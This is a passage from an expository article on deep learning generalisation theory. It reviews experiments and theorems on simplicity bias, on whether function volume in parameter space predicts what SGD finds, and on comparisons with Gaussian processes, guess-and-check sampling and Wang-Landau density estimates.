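The measure of complexity was the critical sample ratio, which is the fraction of images that are critical. An image is critical if another input within a distance r of it gets a different label, so a low ratio means that few images lie near a boundary between labels. Lower ratios correlated strongly with higher probabilities of the labelling.

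This is weaker evidence than the Boolean experiment. The probabilities are approximations, and converting real-valued outputs to labels seems to overestimate them. The critical sample ratio measures how jagged a labelling is, not how long its description is. Similar images also tend to have correlated outputs in this kind of Gaussian process, so some association between smoothness and probability was likely from the start.

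### Weakening the bias with larger weights

In ReLU networks the bias barely changes with the initialisation, which makes it hard to show that the bias, and not some other property, makes the networks generalise. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025, first released as a preprint in 2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues avoided this problem by using tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. Their network had seven binary inputs and ten layers of width 40, and they varied the weight scale σ_w, the standard deviation of the Gaussian for the initial weights, from 1 to 8.

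With small weights, the activations for two similar inputs become more similar with each layer, which physicists call the ordered regime. With large weights, small differences grow from layer to layer until similar inputs give practically unrelated outputs, which is the chaotic regime. The transition is near σ_w = 1.

The nearly flat distribution of volume over complexity levels, mentioned earlier, occurred at σ_w = 1, where the network behaved much like a ReLU network. The distribution skewed towards complex functions occurred at σ_w = 8. Mingard and colleagues (2025) estimate that even at σ_w = 8, each of the simplest functions was about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the average probability is only 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so each of the simplest functions had a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and it would take tens of trillions of draws to see a particular one. At σ_w = 1, if the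 Zipf law is roughly right there too, a hundred draws would be enough to see the most common function.

They then trained both networks to zero training error on 64 of the 128 inputs, from 1,000 random starts, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit such a training set, and a learner that picks among them uniformly does no better than chance. The network with σ_w = 8 made far more errors on simple targets than the one with σ_w = 1, and both did badly on very complex targets. The functions they learned were typically simpler than the target for σ_w = 1 and more complex than the target for σ_w = 8. In a related test with 100 training examples and 10⁴ samples, the complexity of the learned functions never went much above 70 for σ_w = 1 or much below 70 for σ_w = 8.

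Changing σ_w also changes where gradient descent starts and how it proceeds, so the difference in errors might have had another cause. Mingard and colleagues therefore tried to predict the results with a formula that makes no reference to gradients:

P(K|S) ∝ P(K) × ⟨(1 − ε(K))^m⟩

P(K) is the total volume of the functions with complexity K, estimated from random draws. The second factor is the fitting probability from the earlier odds calculation, averaged over the five most accurate functions of that complexity. With m = 64, a function that is wrong on one of the 128 inputs has a 61% chance of fitting the data, and a function that is wrong on 13 has about a 0.1% chance.

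The most accurate functions usually have a complexity close to the target's, so the data factor peaks around that complexity, and the peak becomes sharper as m grows. The flat distribution of volume at σ_w = 1 leaves the peak roughly where it is, while the skewed distribution at σ_w = 8 shifts the result towards complex functions. For three targets and several training set sizes, the formula reproduced the main trends in the complexity of the functions that training found. Averaging over 1 or 50 functions instead of 5 made little difference.

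The formula predicts how complex the learned functions are, not how many errors they make. It also leaves out all but the best few functions at each level, so at most it should get the general shape right. But it accounts for the contrast between the two networks, which an explanation based only on the optimiser would have to explain in some other way.

Mingard and colleagues (2025) also discarded every learned function above a set complexity limit. For the uniform learner, raising the limit beyond the target's complexity steadily increased the error. For the network with σ_w = 1, it made hardly any difference because that network rarely learned the more complex functions. A strong bias toward simple functions can therefore prevent overfitting, as limited capacity does in classical theory.

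The trends looked similar on images. Fully connected tanh networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images made more errors as σ_w or the number of layers grew. In 20,000 random draws for the digits, critical sample ratios shifted higher when σ_w rose from 1 to 2. When Mingard and colleagues corrupted 25% or 50% of the training labels, the advantage of the more strongly biased network shrank. They could not calculate the data factor for systems this large, so the explanation relies on the resemblance to the Boolean case.

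### Which components produce the bias

The difference between ReLU and tanh turns out to be part of a wider pattern. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, looked at untrained networks with real-valued inputs, mostly just two, so that they could draw each function as a greyscale image. They measured complexity in three ways: by compressing the outputs, by breaking the function down into polynomials, and by breaking it down into waves. The last of these is an average frequency,

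C = Σ k·c(k) / Σ c(k)

where c(k) is the size of the component with frequency k. A smooth image has a low value and white noise a high one. The three measures were closely correlated.

| Component | Effect on the complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Low at any depth and weight scale |
| GELU, Swish and SELU (smoother relatives of ReLU) | Low, but rises slightly with depth and weight scale |
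| Tanh, Gaussian and sine units | Rises steeply with depth and weight scale |
| Layer normalisation (rescaling each layer's activations to a standard mean and variance) | Removes the effect of weight scale |
| Residual connections (adding a layer's input to its output) | Keep complexity low at any depth |
| Gating (multiplying activations by one another) | Raises complexity, even with ReLU |
| Width | No effect |

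Some of these effects have a simple mechanism. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so larger weights stretch the function without making it oscillate more. Larger weights make a tanh unit behave more like a step function, because they increase its inputs. Residual connections let the signal bypass the nonlinearities, whose effects would otherwise compound with depth.

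Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for any frequency, by using as its parameters the sizes and offsets of the waves that make up its function. With random parameters, its functions looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless because nothing made it generalise. This is a good counterexample to the idea that any sufficiently flexible network favours simple functions. It also suggests that gradient descent alone does not supply enough bias for a network to generalise.

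A bias towards simplicity is a disadvantage when the target is complex. In one task, networks had to add several integers from 0 to 15 and decide whether the remainder after division by M was at most M/2. Smaller values of M make the label flip more often as the inputs change. A ReLU network could fit the training data perfectly when M was 10, 7 or 4, but it generalised only when M was 10. Teney and colleagues then tuned a constant that multiplies the input of every unit, and some networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units solved all three versions. The best value of the constant was higher for more complex versions. Networks with other units failed at every value, so matching a network's overall level of complexity to the task's isn't enough.

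In another task, each image showed a digit and a band of colour, and both predicted the training label equally well. Networks whose random functions were simple relied on the colour. Networks whose random functions were of intermediate complexity relied more on the digit, but accuracy on the digit fell again when the random functions were more complex still. The designers could therefore change which predictor a network learned by adjusting a constant.

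Teney and colleagues tested whether trained networks are simple because they stay near a simple starting function. They took an architecture with a simplicity bias and started training from parameters that gave a complex function. Training still did not lead to complex solutions. They conclude that the architecture influences both the untrained function and the trained one.

*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) likewise attributes the bias to design choices, especially activation functions, but grants that the bias works very well on average. According to *Sometimes less is more* (2026), networks with specialised activation functions can even have a bias towards complexity. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLU, layer normalisation and residual connections may have become popular partly because they favour simple functions. If so, the networks in common use are a selected sample,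 and their bias is weak evidence about networks in general.

### Untrained transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, combine components that raise the complexity of the functions random networks compute with others that lower it. Attention, which lets each position in a text draw on the others, raises complexity by multiplying activations together. Layer normalisation, residual connections and GELU units lower it.

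Teney and colleagues generated text from the 2019 language model GPT-2 with random parameters instead of trained ones. For each of 1,000 sequences, they drew new parameters, supplied one random token (a word or part of a word), and had the model add 100 more, choosing the most probable token each time. The sequences were relatively simple by the Lempel-Ziv measure. Replacing the model's GELU activation function with ReLU made them simpler, while SELU, tanh and sine made them more complex, as did larger activations.

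These results agree with those for simpler networks, but the experiment measures the complexity of one output, not of the function. A model that always picks the most probable token and takes its own output as input can easily start repeating itself, and repetitive text compresses well even if the function that produced it is complicated.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, study the function itself. Their transformers read a string of N bits and accept or reject it. The sensitivity of a string is the number of its bits that would change the answer if flipped one at a time. Three functions show the possibilities:

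- PARITY, which asks whether the number of ones is even, has sensitivity N on every string.
- FIRST, which returns the first bit, has sensitivity 1 on every string.
- MAJORITY, which asks whether there are more ones than zeros, has sensitivity 0 on most strings, because a single flip matters only when the count is nearly even.

Their main theorem concerns a transformer with L layers and D-dimensional activations, whose parameters come from a uniform distribution or from certain Gaussians. With probability 1, once N is large enough, at least

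N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

strings have sensitivity 0. The proof works by bounding how much layer normalisation can amplify the effect of one flipped bit. Amplification is large only when a layer's activations are almost equal to one another, and the parameters that cause this fill very little of the space. Outside those danger zones, the influence of a single bit shrinks as the string gets longer.

PARITY and FIRST have no strings of sensitivity 0, so for long enough inputs the parameters that compute them have zero volume. The theorem does not exclude MAJORITY, and Kövér and colleagues conjecture that its volume is positive. They also compared the random transformer with a Boolean function chosen uniformly at random. The transformer's function has at least one string of sensitivity 0 with probability 1, compared with about 63% for the uniformly chosen function, so the transformer's bias toward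 such functions does not merely reflect how many of them exist.

However, "large enough" is a restrictive condition. With 12 layers and 768 dimensions, the exponent is about 27, and for strings shorter than roughly 200 bits the formula would require more strings than exist. The theorem also counts a function as computed only if every output clears a fixed margin. This excludes a transformer that gets the right answer with less and less confidence as the input grows, although it would count under the definition of P(f) used for the Boolean network.

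For shorter strings, the evidence is experimental. Kövér and colleagues initialised transformers of many sizes in four ways, and in every case the sensitivities were heavily skewed towards zero, even more than the theorem predicts. The skew persisted after training. Transformers learned MAJORITY and, at moderate lengths, FIRST, but failed on PARITY.

A function with a short description can have zero volume in this sense. Few functions have a shorter description than FIRST, which returns the first bit of its input, yet its volume is zero for long inputs. MAJORITY, which requires counting, may well have a positive volume. Low sensitivity is a kind of simplicity, but it ranks these two functions differently than program length does.

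### How far the first premise holds

The seven-input experiments support only the weaker version of the first premise, which compares a typical simple function with a typical complex one. The distribution over complexity levels is nearly flat, as in the borderline case described earlier, where simple functions do not occupy most of the volume.

*Neural Redshift* seems to contradict this, since nearly all of its random ReLU networks were simple. The difference probably comes from the choice of inputs. Neighbouring points on a fine two-dimensional grid are almost identical, so a smooth function gives them similar outputs and the list of outputs compresses well. The 128 corners of a seven-dimensional cube are much further apart, so a function that is smooth between them can still produce an irregular list. The share of volume that simple functions occupy therefore depends on the inputs used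 to tell functions apart, as well as on the measure of complexity.

The premise is well supported for ReLU networks and for tanh networks with moderate initial weights, but it fails for tanh networks with large initial weights and for the network built from waves. Direct counts of P(f) exist only for very small sets of inputs, 128 in the main experiments. For larger systems, the evidence comes from approximations based on infinitely wide networks, compressed samples of text, and a theorem about very long strings. All of these point towards smooth or insensitive functions, which is a narrower conclusion than a preference for functions with the shortest descriptions.

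## How often training finds each function, compared with its volume

The second step of the argument, that training finds functions roughly in proportion to their volume, rests mainly on experiments. In 2020, Mingard and colleagues tested it by estimating both the optimiser probability P_OPT(f|S) and the posterior P_B(f|S) for the same functions.

### Estimating the two probabilities

The main experiment used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, with even digits labelled 0 and odd digits labelled 1. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units, and the training set had 10,000 images. The functions differed only in their labels for 100 test images. To estimate P_OPT, Mingard and colleagues counted how often each set of 100 labels appeared in a million SGD runs.

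Guess-and-check cannot estimate P_B here, because a random network would practically never label 10,000 images correctly. The estimate therefore uses the network's infinitely wide limit, the Gaussian process mentioned earlier. The network's output for an image is a sum over the hidden units of the last layer, each multiplied by its own random weight. A sum of very many small independent terms has a nearly Gaussian distribution. The outputs for two images share the same weights, so they are correlated, more strongly when the images activate the hidden units in similar ways. In the limit, the outputs for all 10,100 images are jointly Gaussian, and the architecture alone determines their covariances.

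A joint Gaussian has a convenient property: if some of its values are known, the rest still follow a Gaussian. Let y be the list of training labels, written as −1 and 1. Let K hold the covariances among the training outputs, k those between training and test outputs, and K_E those among the test outputs. Given the training labels, the test outputs have

mean = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

covariance = K_E − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

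where I is the identity matrix and σ² is a small allowance for error, set to 0.002. Each draw from this distribution gives 100 numbers. Positive numbers become the label 1 and the others 0, so one draw gives one function. A million draws gave the estimate of P_B.

The formulas condition on something slightly different from the definition of P_B. They require the training outputs to be close to −1 or 1, while guess-and-check accepts any network whose training outputs have the correct sign. The corresponding training method uses the squared loss, which penalises the squared distance between each output and its target of −1 or 1.

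Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss instead, which penalises giving the correct label a low probability. To compare P_B with training on that loss, Mingard and colleagues needed a further approximation, expectation propagation, which tends to underestimate the probabilities. They corrected for this by multiplying all the estimates for a system by a constant, which was 3.59 for MNIST but about 115,000 for a network that classified film reviews. The cross-entropy results are therefore better evidence about the relative probabilities of functions than about their absolute probabilities.

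### The match on handwritten digits

With the squared loss, 913 functions appeared in both the SGD runs and the Gaussian-process draws, making up 97.70% of the runs and 99.96% of the draws. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under either method. The two methods' probabilities for these functions usually agreed to within a factor of ten, whereas the average function that fits the training set has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The mean test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

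This is strong evidence that SGD does not need a special preference of its own to find good functions on this task. However, the 913 functions are not independent confirmations. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, and that a few images accounted for most of them. Multiplying the probabilities of getting each image right or wrong therefore predicts a function's probability quite accurately. Ten difficult images can produce 1,024 different functions, and if SGD and the Gaussian process have similar error rates on those ten images, they will give similar probabilities to all 1,024 functions.

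Any good classifier might have trouble with the same images, in which case the match would reveal little about volume. A third method, the neural tangent kernel, provides a check. Its mean error was 1.69%, between the other two, but the functions found in ten million samples from it made up only 65.8% of the SGD runs, partly because it strongly favoured one function with two errors. A similar error rate therefore does not guarantee similar function probabilities, so the closer match between SGD and the Gaussian process is informative. The kernel describes gradient descent in the limit of infinite width and infinitely small steps, so one might expect it to predict SGD better than random sampling does. Mingard and colleagues were surprised by the mismatch and suggested that the infinitely small steps might be responsible.

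### Other networks and data

The agreement was less complete elsewhere. The table compares results for the squared loss, where the estimates of P_B are most reliable. "Shared functions" are those that appeared in both samples.

| Network and data | Mean test error, optimiser | Mean test error, Gaussian process | Optimiser runs on shared functions | Posterior on shared functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
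| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.70% | 99.96% |
| Fully connected, radar signals from the ionosphere | 4.59% | 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |
| LSTM (a network that reads text in sequence), film reviews | 5.22% | 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| Fully connected, MNIST with 20% of training labels randomised | 13.4% | 5.80% | 24.3% | 99.3% |

Some of the low percentages may come from small samples. The film-review comparison, for instance, used only 2,200 trained networks. When probability is spread over many functions, even two small samples from the same distribution will each contain many functions that the other lacks.

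Sampling noise can't easily explain the last row, where the optimiser made more than twice as many errors as the Gaussian process, so training found worse functions than their volumes would predict. This result fits the earlier explanation that volumes differ too little under label noise to dominate the outcome. But that explanation also limits the claim that volume predicts training well to cases where a few functions hold most of the posterior.

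Training set size had a similar effect. With 1,000 MNIST images, functions found by the Gaussian process made up only about 40% of the results from Adagrad, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each parameter. With 5,000 or more, the overlap was nearly complete.

At the other extreme, a convolutional network trained on images of clothing found the same function as the Gaussian process more than 99% of the time. The agreement is impressive, but it covers only one function. In other experiments on the same images, Mingard and colleagues added max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of the image. This made the most accurate function more probable both under the posterior and after training, as we would expect if architecture improves generalisation by changing volumes.

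Mingard and colleagues also ran a comparison that did not need the wide-network approximation. They took the network with seven binary inputs described earlier, drew its parameters 10¹⁰ times, and kept the draws that fitted the training data, which were 32 of the 128 possible inputs. The frequencies among those draws estimate P_B directly. For every target they tried, these frequencies correlated with those from SGD and had similar magnitudes. With the cross-entropy loss, SGD found the most probable functions about twice as often as random sampling did. The targets had to be fairly simple, because otherwise too few random draws would have fitted the data.

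### Optimisers and batch size

P_B does not depend on the optimiser, so if two optimisers find a function at different rates on the same network and data, something other than volume must cause the difference.

Mingard and colleagues trained the MNIST network with four variants of SGD, using the cross-entropy loss and batches of 128 images. The mean errors were 2.63% for Adagrad, 2.20% for Adam, 1.23% for Adadelta and 1.02% for RMSprop. P_B correlated well with the results of all four, but Adagrad's mean error was still more than two and a half times RMSprop's.

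The error also depended on batch size. With Adam, it rose from 1.13% for batches of 32 images to 2.20% for batches of 128 and 2.67% for batches of 512. Making the steps four times as large with batches of 512 reduced the error to 2.14%, and the probabilities of the most common functions then closely matched those for batches of 128. With the squared loss, however, larger batches improved generalisation.

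Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order effects. They argue that volume explains why overparameterised networks generalise at all, when random guessing on this task would give an error of 50%. In their view, the optimiser matters mainly for reducing an error that is already small.

A factor of two or three is small only compared with the enormous range of volumes. If two functions that fit the data have similar volumes, an effect of this size can decide which one training usually finds. Both functions could do well on the test set and still differ in ways that matter elsewhere.

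### Limits of the comparison

A million samples can give a reasonable estimate only for functions with a probability of about 10⁻⁵ or more. The plotted comparison therefore covers at most the top five orders of magnitude of a range that Mingard and colleagues estimate to span hundreds, so the claim that training follows volume across the whole range is mostly extrapolation. They infer that SGD must also find inaccurate functions very rarely, but describe the exact relationship for those functions as a conjecture.

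The Gaussian process approximation is another limitation. The network's 1,024-unit layers are wide compared with its inputs, which makes the approximation more accurate but the test less representative of networks that are narrow for their task. Mingard and colleagues mention other researchers who used Monte Carlo sampling to approximate the posterior for finite-width networks and found larger differences from SGD.

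All the tasks had just two classes, and the test sets had 50 or 100 examples. Doubling the size of the test set roughly squares the number of samples needed, so direct comparisons on larger test sets quickly become impossible. A second set of 100 MNIST images gave similar results.

The test images also came from the same source as the training images. A commenter on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a forum post about the experiments, was not very surprised that the distributions matched on such data. Two methods can agree on nearly every handwritten digit and still classify a letter, a photograph or random noise differently. The experiments did not measure P_B or P_OPT on such inputs, where functions that fit the training data can differ most.

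### Feature learning

The same discussion raised a more fundamental objection, that if large networks succeed because they learn features, a match between SGD and a Gaussian process on small tasks may not carry over to them. Features are intermediate quantities that a network's hidden layers compute, such as whether an image contains a wheel. In feature learning, training changes the early layers so that they compute features useful for the task. The Gaussian process doesn't do this, because the training data affect only how it combines a huge number of random features.

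One of the researchers behind the experiments replied in the comments that they use the Gaussian process only to measure volume near the initialisation, so it should not matter whether the process learns features. He also conjectured that, under random sampling, freezing randomly drawn early layers and sampling only the last layer gives the same posterior over functions as sampling the whole network. On this view, feature learning lets a network of limited width express functions that would otherwise require an enormous number of random features, but it does not improve the network's bias towards good functions.

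The claim about frozen layers holds at infinite width but needs a qualification at finite width. Suppose that half of all draws of the early layers let a random last layer fit the data with probability 0.1, and the other half with probability 0.001. Guess-and-check on the whole network would get 99% of its successes from the first half. Freezing each draw and resampling the last layer until it fits would get only 50% from the first half. The two methods agree only if each frozen draw is weighted by its probability of fitting the data. At infinite width this probability is the same for all draws, so the weighting makes no difference. In a narrower network, guess-and-check selects early layers that suit the data, a crude kind of feature learning that the Gaussian process leaves out.

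SGD may learn features differently from random sampling. The commenter who raised the objection expected that SGD could develop a single unit that detects cars, while a Gaussian process would have to imitate one with a large combination of random features, which would probably generalise worse. Two theoretical results also came up in the discussion. One shows that when infinitely wide networks are sampled from the posterior, the distribution of the weights changes only in the last layer. The other, by Greg Yang, shows that some infinitely wide networks learn features under SGD if the initial weights and step sizes are scaled suitably. Together, they mean that random sampling and SGD can behave differently even at infinite width.

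They do not settle which description fits the networks people use. A second researcher involved in the work doubted that practitioners used Yang's scaling, and knew of no evidence that SGD-trained networks consistently beat the equivalent Gaussian processes by a wide margin. He also accepted that the tasks in the experiments were too small to support confident conclusions about harder ones. The evidence for the second premise therefore comes mostly from settings where feature learning was least likely to matter.

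### Why SGD might or might not sample by volume

Gradient descent goes downhill from wherever it starts, so there is no obvious reason for it to resemble random sampling. Mingard and colleagues argue informally that if one function takes up vastly more of the parameter space than another, its basin of attraction will probably be larger too, because only a very peculiar landscape would reverse such a big difference. They compare this to the evolution of RNA, where a population tends to reach common structures before natural selection can act on rare ones. The argument predicts a rough correlation between a function's volume and how often training finds it, but only when volumes differ greatly.

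There is also a version of gradient descent that provably samples from the posterior. Langevin dynamics adds random noise to each gradient step, with the same strength in every direction and at every point. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, write it as

dω/dt = −dC/dω + η(t)

Here ω stands for the parameters, C for the cost, and η for noise whose variance is proportional to a "temperature" T. The cost is the cross-entropy summed over the training set plus a penalty on large weights, λω²/2.

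To see where this process settles, let p(ω) be the density of a large number of networks that follow it. With a single parameter, the gradient carries networks downhill at a rate of p·dC/dω, while the noise spreads them from crowded regions to emptier ones at a rate of T·dp/dω. The density stops changing when the two flows cancel:

p·dC/dω + T·dp/dω = 0, which gives p(ω) ∝ e^(−C/T)

The same solution holds for many parameters. At T = 1 the density is e^(−C), the product of the probability that the network gives to the training labels and a Gaussian prior on the weights. By Bayes' rule, this product is proportional to the posterior over parameters. The chance of being in a particular valley is the integral of e^(−C) over that valley, so it depends on both the valley's depth and its width. P_B is the special case in which the data term is zero wherever the network fits every example and infinite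 elsewhere. A smooth loss can only approximate this.

Ordinary SGD differs from Langevin dynamics in several ways. Its noise comes from the random choice of batches, so it is stronger in some directions than in others and changes as the parameters move. If a network fits every example exactly under the squared loss, each example's gradient is zero, so the noise disappears and SGD stops, whereas Langevin dynamics would keep moving. Many training runs also have no penalty on large weights, so nothing plays the role of the prior. The result for Langevin dynamics holds only in the long run, which may be impractically long, while Mingard and colleagues stopped most of their networks at the first error-free pass.

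Smith and Le derive a noise scale for SGD of roughly εN/B, where ε is the step size, N the number of training examples and B the batch size. In a small network trained on MNIST, test accuracy was highest at an intermediate batch size, and the best batch size grew in proportion to ε, as the formula predicts. The formula also fits the experiment in which larger steps compensated for larger batches, since multiplying both ε and B by four leaves the noise scale unchanged. However, that experiment used Adam rather than SGD, for which the formula was derived.

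Even a tiny amount of batch noise can have a large effect in the long run. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, illustrate this with two weights in series, u and w, and the loss (uwx − y)². Only the product uw affects the output, so doubling u and halving w changes nothing. Three training methods then treat these equivalent settings differently:

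- Gradient descent with very small steps and no noise keeps u² − w² at its starting value.
- SGD drives u² − w² to zero, so the two weights end up equal in size.
- Gradient descent with added Langevin noise lets u² − w² drift without limit, because this example has no penalty on large weights.

ReLU networks have the same symmetry, since multiplying the weights going into a unit by a positive number and dividing the weights coming out by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Ziyin and colleagues conclude that SGD is more likely to reach some solutions than others with the same loss.

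This rules out the idea that SGD samples parameter settings uniformly from those that fit the data. It is weaker evidence against the claim about functions, because in the example all settings with the same product uw compute the same function. SGD could sample parameters very unevenly and still find each function about as often as expected from its volume. Theory does not guarantee this, so support for the second premise has to come from experiments.

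### Gradient descent on the two-input unit

For the two-input unit, we can calculate exactly how the results of training differ from those of sampling by volume. With equal variances and the single training example (1,1)→1, sampling by volume gives "x1 or x2" half the time, and "x1" and "x2" a quarter of the time each.

On the training example, the weighted sum is z = w1 + w2. The loss depends on the weights only through z, so its gradient is the same for both weights. Each training step therefore changes both weights by the same amount and leaves w1 − w2 unchanged.

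Suppose training takes very small steps and stops at the first correct answer. Half of all starting weights already have a positive sum, so they do not move. They contribute 1/4 to the probability of "x1 or x2" and 1/8 each to "x1" and "x2". From the other half, both weights rise together until their sum is just above zero. One weight is then positive and the other is negative and almost equal in size, so the unit computes "x1" if w1 started out larger and "x2" if w2 did. Each case has probability 1/4. In total, "x1 or x2" has probability 1/4 and each of the others has 3/8, so the function with the largest volume is the least likely result.

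If training continues with the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−z)), which is the cross-entropy loss for two classes, the outcome is the reverse. This loss shrinks as z grows but never reaches zero, so both weights keep rising. Eventually both are positive, and the unit computes "x1 or x2" whatever its starting weights. This agrees with a theorem by Soudry and co-authors, cited by Mingard and colleagues, that gradient descent on this type of model approaches the largest-margin solution, which separates the classes by the greatest distance relative to the size of the weights. Here, that solution has equal positive weights.

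The approach can be slow because the gradient shrinks as z grows. From (3, −1), where the unit computes "x1", the second weight takes about 250 steps of size 0.1 to reach zero. From (3, −3), it takes about 2,000.

With the squared loss and a target output of 1, training stops when z = 1. The result is "x1 or x2" if the starting weights differed by less than 1. This happens with a probability of about 0.52 when the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1.

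| Method | x1 or x2 | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling by volume | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Very small steps, stopped at the first correct answer | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Logistic loss, continued indefinitely | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared loss with target 1, trained until z = 1 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Drawing random weights and conditioning on w1 + w2 = 1 gives exactly the last row, because the sum and the difference of the two weights are independent. This is a small case of a general result that, for linear models with Gaussian starting weights, gradient descent on the squared loss gives exact samples from the posterior. Like the Gaussian-process calculation for MNIST, that posterior conditions on the value of the output, not only its sign. How closely the last row resembles the first depends on the scale of the weights. With a standard deviation of 2, the probability of "x1 or x2" falls to 0.28.

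The results can also match volume by accident, depending on when training stops. As training with the logistic loss continues, the share of starting weights that give "x1 or x2" rises steadily from 1/4 to 1, and it matches the function's volume only when it passes through 1/2.

These results are not evidence about wide networks. The unit has only three functions that fit its data, and the largest has twice the volume of the others. The informal argument that training finds functions about as often as their volumes predict applies when volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, as they do for the MNIST network. Differences that large could outweigh the effects that determine the outcome here.

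## Whether random networks that fit the data generalise as well

Comparing volumes with training results function by function is feasible only when a few functions dominate. Guess-and-check, which draws networks at random and keeps those that fit the training set, allows a broader test of the volume hypothesis. If generalisation comes mainly from volume, these networks should do about as well on new data as trained networks. If they do much worse, training must favour solutions that are unusual among those that fit. This test is easier to pass than the comparison of P_B with P_OPT, because two methods can have the same accuracy and still make different mistakes.

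### Guess-and-check on a few images

Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, compared guess-and-check with SGD on small training sets. For guess-and-check, they drew every parameter uniformly between −1 and 1, and they describe volume as the method's only bias in their conference slides. Its test accuracy was comparable to that of SGD. Pattern Search, which tries changes to the parameters and keeps those that help, without calculating gradients, also had comparable accuracy. It doesn't sample by volume, though, so its success shows only that networks can generalise without gradient-based training.

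The training sets had to be small because the number of draws needed to fit them grows exponentially with the number of examples. Random labelling fits 16 examples from two classes about once in 65,536 draws, and 32 examples about once in 4.3 billion.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the agreement to the way Chiang and colleagues had initialised SGD. They trained 2,000 small convolutional networks with SGD on 16 images to tell the digit 0 from 7, and found 2,000 more networks by guess-and-check. With starting weights between −1 and 1, the SGD networks averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and the guess-and-check networks 82.8%. With Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that scales each layer's starting weights to the number of inputs per unit, the SGD networks reached 96.3%.

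The difference arises because large weights produce large outputs. Once SGD classifies the training images correctly, the cross-entropy loss is close to zero, the gradients almost vanish, and training practically stops with the images still near the boundary between the classes. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess-and-check, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of these ReLU networks by a positive number changes the size of the outputs but not which class the network predicts. Each function therefore has the same volume whatever the width of the uniform distribution, so volume alone cannot explain why SGD's error fell from 16.4% to 3.7%.

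Chiang and colleagues also compared networks with similar losses. Scaling up the weights lowers the raw loss without changing any answers, so they divided the output by the product of the sizes of the weight matrices before computing the loss. When they compared networks this way, guess-and-check improved as the networks became wider. Peleg and Hein instead divided the output by the steepest rate at which it changed with the input on the available images, because the resulting loss is more closely related to the distance from the decision boundary. At a given value of this loss, guess-and-check became worse with width. Peleg and Hein therefore based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which doesn't depend on how the loss is normalised.

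In further experiments with up to 32 training images, widening the networks left average accuracy about the same under guess-and-check but improved it under SGD. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. Although these networks already fitted the training data perfectly, further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. At this scale, SGD moves away from the typical network that fits the data towards networks that generalise better.

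The typical random network that fit 16 examples still reached 82.8% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing, so much of the ability to generalise was present without any training.

### The Wang-Landau algorithm

Guess-and-check is too slow for hundreds of images in ten classes. Physicists have a similar problem when they count the arrangements of a material's atoms that have a particular, very rare energy. *Density of states in neural networks* (Mele, Menichetti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a single unit with 100 weights, each either −1 or 1. The unit has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible settings, and checking them all at one per nanosecond would take more than 10¹³ years.

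The Wang-Landau algorithm, published in 2001, estimates the relative numbers without listing the settings. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko apply it to networks in which each weight is −1 or 1. Let g(A,Q) be the number of weight settings that get A training images and Q test images right. The algorithm walks through the settings as follows.

1. Set the estimate of g to 1 for every pair (A,Q), set a count of visits H to 0, and set a factor f to e, about 2.718.
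2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, typically between three and nine, and calculate the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A,Q)/g(A′,Q′)). Otherwise go back to the previous setting.
4. Multiply g by f at the current pair and add 1 to its count in H.
5. When the visits are spread almost evenly, for instance when the least visited pair has at least 80% of the average, reset H to zero, replace f with its square root, and carry on.
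6. Stop when the natural logarithm of f has fallen to 2⁻¹⁷, which takes 17 rounds.

Step 3 makes the walk less likely to move to results that many settings produce. Suppose 1,000 times as many settings give 70% test accuracy as give 80%. An unguided walk would spend 1,000 times as long at 70% as at 80%. With the correct g, the walk accepts one in 1,000 proposed moves from 80% to 70% and every proposed move back, so it spends equal time at both. If the visits are uneven, the estimate of g is still wrong, and step 4 corrects it by raising g at the accuracies the walk has visited.

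Among settings with no training errors, guess-and-check would most probably reach the test accuracy Q with the largest g. Finding this accuracy requires only the relative sizes of g, not the total number of settings. Pakman and colleagues divided the range of accuracies into overlapping sections, gave each section its own walk, and let neighbouring walks swap settings. Even so, their longest run took 645 hours, with about 970 million steps per walk.

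### Density estimates that favour random sampling

Ge Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, had already used the algorithm on networks with continuous weights. Entropy here means the logarithm of the volume of a region in parameter space. The networks had three or four hidden layers of six or eight ReLU units, and the task was to identify which arm of a two-armed spiral a point belonged to, given 20 training points from each arm. Zhang compared the test accuracy of networks trained with the Adam optimiser with the volume-weighted average over all networks that had the same training loss. The trained networks scored between 71% and 78%, and the averages were between 83% and 87%. Randomly sampled networks therefore did better on average than trained ones, the opposite of what Peleg and Hein found.

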